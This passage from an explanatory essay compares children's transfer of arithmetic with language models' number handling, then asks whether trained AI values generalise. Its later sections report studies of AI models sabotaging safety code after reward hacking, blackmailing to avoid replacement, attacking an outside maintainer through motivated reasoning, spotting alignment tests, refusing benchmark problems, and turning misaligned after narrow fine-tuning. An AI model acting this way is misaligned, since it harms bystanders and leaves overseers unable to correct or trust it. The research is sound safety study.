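Guessing would give 50%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so their difficulty was with comparing across notations. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model whose internal activity isn't public, answered 94% of the mixed comparisons correctly.

If the activity in the small models contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can find the larger number by subtracting one logarithm from the other, so the probe's success doesn't prove that the models had already computed which was larger. In four of the seven models, however, the probe was much more accurate than predicting each number's size separately and comparing the predictions. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those models do compare the numbers internally.

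Some of the wrong answers had little to do with number. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the example, and it switched positions when the researchers reversed the example.

The gap between what the probe could read and what the models answered resembles the hint experiments, in which students remembered a useful story but rarely used it unprompted. All the models improved with more worked examples, though the gains levelled off at about five. But the examples gave more help than the students' hint, because they also showed how to answer. Even with five examples, the small models were close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%, so prompting alone didn't let them use all the information the probe could read.

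Fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Average accuracy reached 95% when the training also rewarded activity from which a probe could read the comparison, although one of the seven models did slightly worse with this addition. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. Their evidence is indirect, because the extra training could have changed other things too. As they acknowledge, they didn't alter the models' activity while the models were answering.

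### Numbers and strings of digits

Even within ordinary notation, "911" can be a quantity or a string of digits, such as a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. One was the number of digits one must insert, delete or change to turn one number into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200. The other depends on relative size and, apart from a small correction for zero, is

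distance = 1 − smaller number / larger number

which is 0.5 for the same pair. On average, the relative distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, the digit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. When the prompt labelled the numbers as integers, the digit distance alone explained 16%, and when it labelled them as strings, 31%. The label shifted the balance but didn't remove either influence.

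"Similar" could reasonably mean having the same digits, so these ratings are not mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues therefore set a task with a right answer. In one example, the target was a chemical concentration of about 785 parts per million, and a model had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The second is closer in quantity, but the first shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube in 37% of such problems and in 47% of problems with five-digit numbers. The corresponding error rates were 11% and 19% for the larger Llama-3.1-70b, and 0.02% and 0.4% for GPT-4o.

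The differences between models show that learning from text doesn't make such errors inevitable. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8b recovered both distances from its activity, but the probe for relative size also picked up some similarity between digits. The model apparently represents both quantity and digits but doesn't separate them well, even when only quantity matters.

### An addition feature in unrelated texts

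There is also evidence that a language model can use the same part of a procedure in very different settings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, while another worked out its last digit. The second path included a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which always gives a total ending in 5.

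The same feature was active in texts that contained no explicit sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. To predict the year of publication, 1995, the model had to add 36 to 1959. The feature contributed to the calculation both here and in the explicit sum, so the two cases share more than a similar arrangement of numbers. But the other steps of the calculation may differ. The researchers also traced the calculation through a simplified replacement for parts of the network, which only approximates the original.

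When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Hoyles and colleagues found that nurses likewise described the method from their training but used others on the ward. A learner's description of its method can therefore be a poor guide to the procedure it uses.

### Shared relations in separate places

Diester and Nieder's monkeys treated dots and digits similarly, although different parietal neurons responded to each. Hu and colleagues describe something comparable in language models, where similar relations among numbers appear in different directions of the same space. In another reply to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, Rafael Núñez argues that separate neurons don't make a concept less abstract. For example, two different neural mechanisms could both support the conclusion that two plus three is five.

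Separate locations can still prevent transfer, even though that argument about concepts is a good one. Suppose a model represents the number m as (m, 0) when it is a price and as (0, m) when it is part of a bare sum. The distances between numbers are then identical in the two settings. But if a later layer has learned to add prices by reading only the first entry, it will read every number in a bare sum as zero. The model can use its adding procedure on bare sums only if another layer first moves the numbers into the first entry.

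Activation patching could test whether a model makes this translation, which similarity scores can't establish. A researcher could replace the activity for 35 in the bare problem 35 × 4 with the activity for 40 from a sentence about prices. If the answer changed from 140 to 160, the later layers could use the market code directly. If it changed only after the researcher applied a linear map between the two subspaces, the two settings would share the same relations between numbers but represent them in different subspaces. The researcher should fit the map on numbers other than 40, so that it can't have learned where to put 40 specifically.

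## Language models given the same calculation in different wording and units

Banerjee and colleagues compared children's scores on problems that mentioned goods and problems that used the same numbers without them. Researchers have tested language models similarly, by keeping a calculation fixed while changing its units, its wording or the country it is set in.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

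To compare 1.2 metres with 110 centimetres, most people would convert 1.2 metres to 120 centimetres. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models do the same. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any steps.

To measure how close two quantities are, they calculated a margin from the numerals r₁ and r₂ and the sizes of the units, s₁ and s₂:

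margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

With logarithms to base 10 and sizes in metres, 110 cm and 1.2 m give

2.04 − 0.08 + (−2) − 0 = −0.04

The margin is negative because 1.2 m is longer, and close to zero because the lengths are similar. If the first length were ten times the second, the margin would be 1.

For both length and mass, the models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder, and models tended to do better with "centimeter" than with "cm". A model could convert units correctly and still make errors near zero if it represented size only approximately, as people do, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models failed to convert.

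### One conversion or two cues

Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models instead weigh two cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. When a model judges whether 5 km or 2 m is longer, both cues point to 5 km. But 110 cm has a larger numeral than 1.2 m and a smaller unit, so the cues conflict. The same is true of 130 cm and 1.2 m, so a model that used only these cues would give the same answer, centimetres or metres, in both comparisons and get one wrong.

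To test this, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other, then fitted linear regressions to predict this preference from different information. The table shows the share of the variation each regression explained for a 4-billion-parameter model comparing metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
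|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The score of 0.022 for the exact margin is weaker evidence against conversion than it looks. Margins hardly vary among close comparisons, so a linear regression predicts almost no preference in any of them. A model that converted perfectly and always strongly preferred the right answer would also score near zero.

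The score of 0.763 is much harder to reconcile with conversion. When two lengths are nearly equal but in different metric units, the larger numeral always goes with the smaller unit, so these two cues are almost no help in judging which length is greater. Yet they predict most of the model's preference. Some of this may come from pairs in the same unit, where the larger numeral is the right answer. A separate score for pairs in different units would show how much.

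Sasaki and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity. They trained a search method to find one part of the activity that carried the difference between the numerals and another that carried the difference between the units. While a model worked on one comparison, they replaced these parts with the corresponding activity from two other comparisons. Suppose the new numerals differ by a factor of 100 in favour of the left-hand quantity, which adds 2 to the margin, and the new units differ by a factor of 1,000 in favour of the right, which subtracts 3. This makes the margin −1, so the model should choose the right-hand quantity.

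In the layers with exact reported figures, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the predicted answer 88% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the parts that best matched the two lengths on a common scale produced the predicted answer less often, though still more often than chance.

These interventions are good evidence that the model uses both differences, but they don't show that it uses them crudely. A model could subtract the logarithms of the numerals, subtract those of the units, and add the results to get the exact margin, which would always give the right answer. The evidence for crude cues therefore comes from the regressions and the errors near equality. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify a single mechanism.

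They also looked at a few answers from a version of the 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning first. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. They report no accuracy score for this model, but the example suggests that a model that can convert units may not do so when it has to answer at once.

### Bare sums and stories

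In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well language models understand a story and how well they do the calculation. In one of the GSM8K word problems they used, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The models had to solve the word problem, do the same calculation without the story, or write down the calculation without solving it. In a fourth version, letters replaced the numbers.

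The table shows how many percentage points four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters gained on average when they could write out their steps.

| Task | Correct answer | Gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the story | 10 | 62.8 |
| Work out the bare sum | 10 | 58.7 |
| Write the sum for the story | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Write the sum for the story with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

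Without written steps, the models were much better at identifying the right calculation than at carrying it out, so removing the story left most of the difficulty in place. On easier problems with only one operation, even small models did well on calculations without a story, often better than on the story versions. Which version is harder therefore depends on how much calculation the problem requires. A researcher who compared only final answers could mistake weak mental arithmetic for a failure to understand the story.

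Cheng and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the models represent an operation the same way in different stories. They copied an 8-billion-parameter model's activity on a subtraction story with letters, x − y, into a run on an addition story with the numbers 5 and 3. Copying it at certain middle layers shifted the answer from 8 towards 2. This worked about equally well when the two stories had unrelated wording, and two other models gave similar results.

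The model applied an operation from one story to the numbers in another, which is better evidence of a shared procedure than equal scores on two tests would be. But both runs involved stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same activity would work in a sum without a story.

### The same problems in other countries

For *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems to settings in Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They changed details such as names, foods and currencies but kept every number. Fourteen models answered each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) also reports consistent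 drops when the setting of GSM8K problems changes from the United States to Africa, India, China, Korea or Japan.

The largest drop Karim and colleagues found is smaller than the 8 points that working children in Delhi lost when matched problems no longer mentioned goods. Unfamiliar culture may not fully explain the drops. One Pakistani problem replaced chocolate bars with sai bhaji, a dish of stewed greens, so two people sell 64 sai bhaji door to door in boxes, which is strange in Pakistan too. Some versions also replaced "wife" with "jija" (a sister's husband), which could change who belongs to a household.

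GSM8K is public, so models may also have seen the original problems during training, in which case any new wording could lower their scores. Rewriting the problems with different American names and foods would control for this. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be the unfamiliar wording rather than the change of country.

Karim and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a region helps, because Mistral Saba, a model trained on Middle Eastern and South Asian text, did better on the Pakistani problems than some larger models. But they also list the Pakistani version among those on which Saba's accuracy fell noticeably.

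### Unfamiliar currencies and measures

Changing the unit can have a much larger effect. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for countries' GDP per person, food prices and distances between cities, first in the unit the models normally used and then in other units. A model's score was 100 minus its average percentage error, with errors above 100% counted as 100%. The table shows how much of their score models lost in unfamiliar units, compared with immediate answers in the usual unit. The large models had at least 70 billion parameters.

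| Fact and usual unit | Large models, immediate answer | Large models, written steps | Small models, immediate answer | Small models, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, US dollars | 72% | none | 77% | 44% |
| Food prices, kilograms | 59% | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| Food prices, pounds | 29% | 9% | 34% | 33% |
| Distances, kilometres | 58% | 4% | 64% | 42% |
| Distances, miles | 73% | 8% | 74% | 50% |

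Having large models write out their steps recovered most of the drop in their scores, but at roughly three to four times the cost. In 91% of currency questions, the models started from dollars and then converted. Asking in a language that matched the unit didn't remove the gap. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower in Korean won than in dollars when the question was in Korean.

Changing the units in these questions also changes the calculation somewhat. To give a country's GDP in dollars, a model only has to recall a figure, but to give it in Eritrean nakfa, it must also know the exchange rate and multiply. The large models must have known most of the exchange rates, since they did well once they could write out their steps. The small models may not have known them, in which case their errors come from missing facts as well as poor conversion.

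Market calculations also allow some rounding, which most tests count as an error. *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of quick estimates involving sums, discounts, taxes, units and tips, and evaluated five small open models on it. Pairing each estimation question with a matched one that requires an exact total would show whether a model can adjust its method to the setting, as the market children did when they rounded prices.

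### How stronger models do

The best-known test of rewording is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new names and numbers, and found lower accuracy on the new versions across 25 models. They interpreted this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change remained significant in four of the eight. But with only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a modest drop, so the other twelve models may also have been affected.

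Rewording affects later models much less. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems by rephrasing them, adding typing errors, changing the layout or inserting irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 98% on the originals and 97% to 99% on the altered versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94% on the originals and 92% to 95% on the altered versions. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences.

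Some models released in 2026 have done well on a harder test. For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues transformed competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, some of which reversed or encoded the text. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which already have successors. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer, and open models also lost far more than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A model that can solve competition problems in scrambled text is unlikely to fail because a problem mentions another food instead of chocolate bars.

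Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training, so it is harder to say how much of this improvement comes from step-by-step reasoning. Bui and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it used the same large models, which did badly when they answered at once and well when they wrote out their steps.

One weakness remained in Golsefid's tests. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually calculated an answer. Like the child in Recife who wrote that the luckier of two fishermen had caught fewer fish, the models did the calculation without checking it against the situation it described.

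### How close the parallel with children is

When a model is more accurate on one version of a calculation than another, and the gap closes once it writes out its steps, the model already had the knowledge but couldn't use it in a single step. A larger model may not show the gap, but it is a different learner, so the smaller model's knowledge may still be tied to particular wording or units even though the larger model's isn't.

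Models that need written steps are more like the Indian pupils, who did badly without paper, than the market children, who did badly with it. The small models that failed even with written steps are more like the market children, although the models lacked an exchange rate, whereas the children had half-learned a procedure.

Moving from a story to a bare sum is also a smaller change for a model than for a child. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, points out that a model breaks both words and mathematical symbols into tokens, so every task is in a sense a word problem. A child who sells at a market also has to switch from speech to writing.

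A model trained on both market talk and textbooks is a poor test of transfer because, like the Brazilian children who both sold sweets and went to school, it has practised in both settings. If it does well in both, it may have learned one general method or two separate ones. Practice seems to have mattered a great deal in early models. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that their accuracy at arithmetic and at converting units of time closely followed how often the numbers involved appeared in text.

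Researchers could rule out practice with a particular unit by inventing one. They might tell a model that a brill is 7 centimetres and ask whether 16 brills or 1.1 metres is longer. The 16 brills are longer, at 112 centimetres, and the model can't have learned this comparison from its training text. To test transfer between market and textbook arithmetic, they would have to control the training, for example by removing every division from the market texts and then asking the model to divide a bill.

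## Whether values learned in one setting hold in others

A sum in an unfamiliar setting tests whether a learner can do the calculation there. With a value such as honesty, we also want to know whether the learner will act on it when lying would benefit it. Developers train AI models on a limited range of situations and then release them into many others, so they need to know, for example, whether a model that behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it works alone on a long task.

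### Alignment by default

Convergence gives some reason to hope that values learned in one setting will hold in others. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth considers whether AI might end up with the values we want if developers carry on as they are. If his natural abstraction hypothesis extends to the things people care about, a network that learns to predict text will acquire a concept of honesty close to ours. Developers then train it on examples that people have labelled honest or dishonest. Some labels will be wrong, but the network already has a concept that fits most of them, and using it is easier than learning a new one, so training only has to select that concept.

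Wentworth gave this outcome a chance of about 10%. It could fail if, for example, the network learns to predict what the labellers will approve of, which fits the labels better than honesty does because it also fits the labellers' mistakes. He has since said he is fairly confident that the things people value are natural abstractions, but less sure that human values themselves are.

Even if the network has the right concept, it must still judge correctly when the concept applies and then act on that judgement. An accountant who commits fraud knows what fraud is and would probably recognise it in someone else's books. Similarly, a language model needs a concept of lying to portray a liar convincingly. It learned to continue both swindlers' letters and judges' rulings, so having the concept does not make it prefer honesty.

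Representing a value, judging by it and acting on it need separate tests. A linear probe can show that a model represents honesty, and a direct question can show whether it judges an act to be dishonest. Testing whether it acts honestly requires a task in which dishonesty would help.

### Tests of honesty in children

Psychologists have known for almost a century that honest conduct in one situation is a poor guide to conduct in another. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal, and published the results in 1928 as *Studies in Deceit*. In some tests, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly copied them, so the researchers could detect any changed answers. Other tests used coins that a child could pocket, party games, and puzzles that children were supposed to do with their eyes shut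 but could not solve without peeking.

The average correlation between cheating on one test and cheating on another was about 0.23, so children's cheating on one test explained only about 5% of the variation in their cheating on another (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The correlation was far higher when the opportunity to cheat was almost the same. Copying from an answer key on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test six months later.

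The second figure matters because a single test is a noisy measure, and noise alone can produce low correlations. If every test were as reliable as the one with the answer key, correcting for noise would raise the average only to

0.23 / 0.79 ≈ 0.29

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits tied to particular situations. They also found that children's knowledge of right and wrong was only weakly related to how the children behaved.

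This conclusion started a long dispute. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed some of the data and found that a single general factor accounted for more than a third of the variation. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that correlations across situations were low for most personality traits, not only honesty. Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists should average over many situations. If single tests correlate at r, the averages of two sets of n tests should correlate at

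nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this gives 0.73. So both sides can be right, since a child's average honesty is fairly stable even though it is hard to predict whether the child will cheat on a particular occasion.

Good average behavior is less reassuring in AI systems, because a model that behaves well in 99 settings can still do serious damage in the hundredth, and developers usually can't test them all.

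Later work by Mischel and Yuichi Shoda suggests that the variation has a pattern. Children at a summer camp differed in which situations made them aggressive. One child might lash out when an adult warned them but not when other children teased them, while another did the reverse. These patterns were fairly stable. The philosopher John Doris argued in 2002 that people mostly have such local traits, and few of the broad virtues moral philosophers describe.

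### Goals and safety training that stay bound

Researchers first showed a similar problem in AI with simple game-playing agents. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but didn't pursue the goal they had intended.

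The goal the agent had learned, to reach the end of the level, did transfer. In training, reaching the end had earned it exactly the same rewards as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, because the agent then earned different rewards for the two.

Safety training for language models can leave the same kind of ambiguity. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to undermine code meant for safety research 12% of the time.

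The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training made up of conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversational tests but still often misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes actions over many steps. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

Anthropic's released Claude 4 models had a related problem. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a model working for a fictional company discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as blackmail. These models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained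 on, including stories about dangerous AI.

In support of this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model's weights and the temptation were the same, so its good conduct seems to have depended partly on the AI being called Claude.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

An incident in July 2026 let researchers directly compare a model's judgement with its conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could perform in hacking exercises. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, though no harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

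If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by going back to a point just before the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

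After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the exercise. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the count fell to 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in cases where they said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted inconsistently with their answers. The other models may have given a cautious answer about harm while doubting that anyone real was involved.

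The gap could be a failure of retrieval, like that of the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it on the tumour problem. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Instructing the model not to attack also usually worked, as a hint did for the students. However, the instruction gave the model the answer, which the students still had to work out from the story after the hint.

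Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, models often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, they pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them most, even compared with less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic also found biased reasoning and recklessness when it investigated several other incidents.

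Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, whether or not their reasoning was sound. They concede that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training. The researchers could help separate the two explanations by adding the model's own answer, that the attack would harm a real person, to the summary before the model continued. If the model then stopped, it had probably failed to think of the harm earlier, but if it carried on, forgetting could not be the reason.

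To measure how common such conduct is, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not try, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's score of zero is not good evidence that it has better values.

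Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but suspicion of an alignment test also appeared much more often in their runs. It appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The improvement may therefore reflect better values or better detection of tests. Hartshorne and May avoided this problem by hiding their ability to check the children's answers, but hiding a test from AI models is becoming harder. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different weakness, since its output in 89% of runs described its tool results as fabricated.

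### Narrow training with broad effects

These results suggest that values are tied to the setting where they were learned, but in other experiments trained behavior has spread much further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

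In a control experiment, a model was trained on equally insecure code, but the users asked for it for educational purposes. This model didn't misbehave on the standard questions. The original model had therefore generalized something closer to the attitude that would explain writing insecure code than to the habit itself.

Other subjects produce the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial and sports examples. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each.

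| Subject of the narrow training | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sport | 27.3% |

The paper also reports that the three kinds of training changed the models' preferences in a similar direction. The researchers paired each of 50 misaligned answers from the medical model with an aligned one. Fine-tuning on finance raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs, and fine-tuning on sport raised it in 49. Each kind of training also raised it in nine of ten further pairs.

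This transfer is much broader than most studies of people find, but uneven, since around 70% of the answers were not misaligned. It can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misconduct almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad conduct. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

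### When good examples hide the bad ones

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples into the training data mostly changes where bad conduct appears, rather than stopping it from spreading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight standard questions both in the usual way and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

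| Model | Usual format, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The questions were still about wishes and boredom, not programming, but a format that resembled the insecure examples brought the misconduct back. Even a training mix with 5% insecure code had some effect. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations could also pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembled code.

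In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only those for fish were harmful. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question about boredom mentioned a "fishing trip" instead of a "road trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with code because the rates were low (1.4% and 4.3% on two other questions shown), but the cue that triggered the misaligned answers was part of the subject and not merely the format.

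Binding and spread may therefore come from the same process. Suppose a model tends to adopt the broadest rule that fits its training data. The table shows which rules fit some simple cases.

| Training data | Broad rule that fits | Narrow rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | Behave badly | Behave badly in code |
| Insecure code and good conversations | None | Behave badly in code |
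| Good conversations only | Behave well | Behave well in conversation |
| Good conversations and good conduct in long tasks | Behave well | Behave well in each, for separate reasons |

In the first case, the model can learn the broad rule and behave badly in other settings too. Training on good conversations rules out the broad rule but not the narrow one, so the model still behaves badly, but only in code. This also fits the reward-hacking study, in which misconduct remained in agentic tasks after safety training in conversation.

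However, the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why a model trained only on insecure code still answers most questions well, or why training on good conversations alone didn't give the Claude 4 models a broad rule of good conduct. Dubiński and colleagues also found that misconduct fell on some questions as the share of insecure code rose, and repeated training runs showed that the drop wasn't noise.

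A model's existing representations may explain some of the unevenness. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that the more the activity on training questions and the activity on test questions lay along the same directions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them.

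This resembles Thorndike's theory of identical elements, except that Zhang and colleagues can measure the overlap. But their evidence is correlational. A better test of causation would be to change the overlap and check whether the spread of misconduct changes with it.

### Training on reasons

If examples of good conduct fit several rules, developers could tell the model which rule they mean. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands the reason for a rule can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention.

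Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the idea by training two copies of a small language model on different documents, then using the same examples to teach both to express certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

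The documents alone don't explain this, though, because copies of the model that read them without learning the cheese preferences generalised less well. The model apparently learned from the documents which values the examples illustrated.

The researchers then applied the method to misconduct in agentic tasks. They wrote documents explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They trained the model on these documents and then on simple conversations. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and learned that it might be replaced.

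| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

This is good evidence that values can transfer from conversation to agentic tasks. But the advantage of the documents may not last with much more training. With enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also came close to zero misconduct without the documents. Harder tests would be needed to tell whether any difference remained.

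Kutasov and colleagues obtained similar results with Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. For a second set, the model that wrote the examples produced new versions while instructed to think about ethics, openness or human authority. In these versions, the AI still resisted the temptation but also explained its values. In a third set, the user, not the AI, faced a temptation, and the AI gave advice.

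| Training data | Average misconduct |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| AI advises a user, first-draft answers | 19% |
| AI advises a user, answers revised to fit the constitution | About 1% |

The advice data were the least like the tests and contained only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of temptations. But the advice setting alone can't explain this success, because training on the first-draft answers hardly helped. Revising those answers reduced misconduct from 19% to about 1%.

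It is less clear that reasons made the difference. The revised answers probably gave better reasons, but they may also have given better advice, and the temporary instructions could have changed the examples' tone and caution as well as their explanations. An experiment could isolate the effect of reasons by keeping each recommendation word for word and replacing only the explanation with an unrelated passage of the same length.

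A low rate of misconduct on a test shows little about a model's behaviour in other settings if the model was trained on scenarios with similar temptations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never chose blackmail in the tests, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Li and colleagues compared three documents with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained them, and the third matched the second's length by adding more specific rules instead. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misconduct, and explanations didn't always work better. Their clearest advantage was in reducing how often models misused a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. Mythos 5 also justified its attack with bad arguments,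 so explanations might reduce that kind of failure too, but Li and colleagues didn't test models on long hacking tasks.

### What the experiments on human transfer predicted

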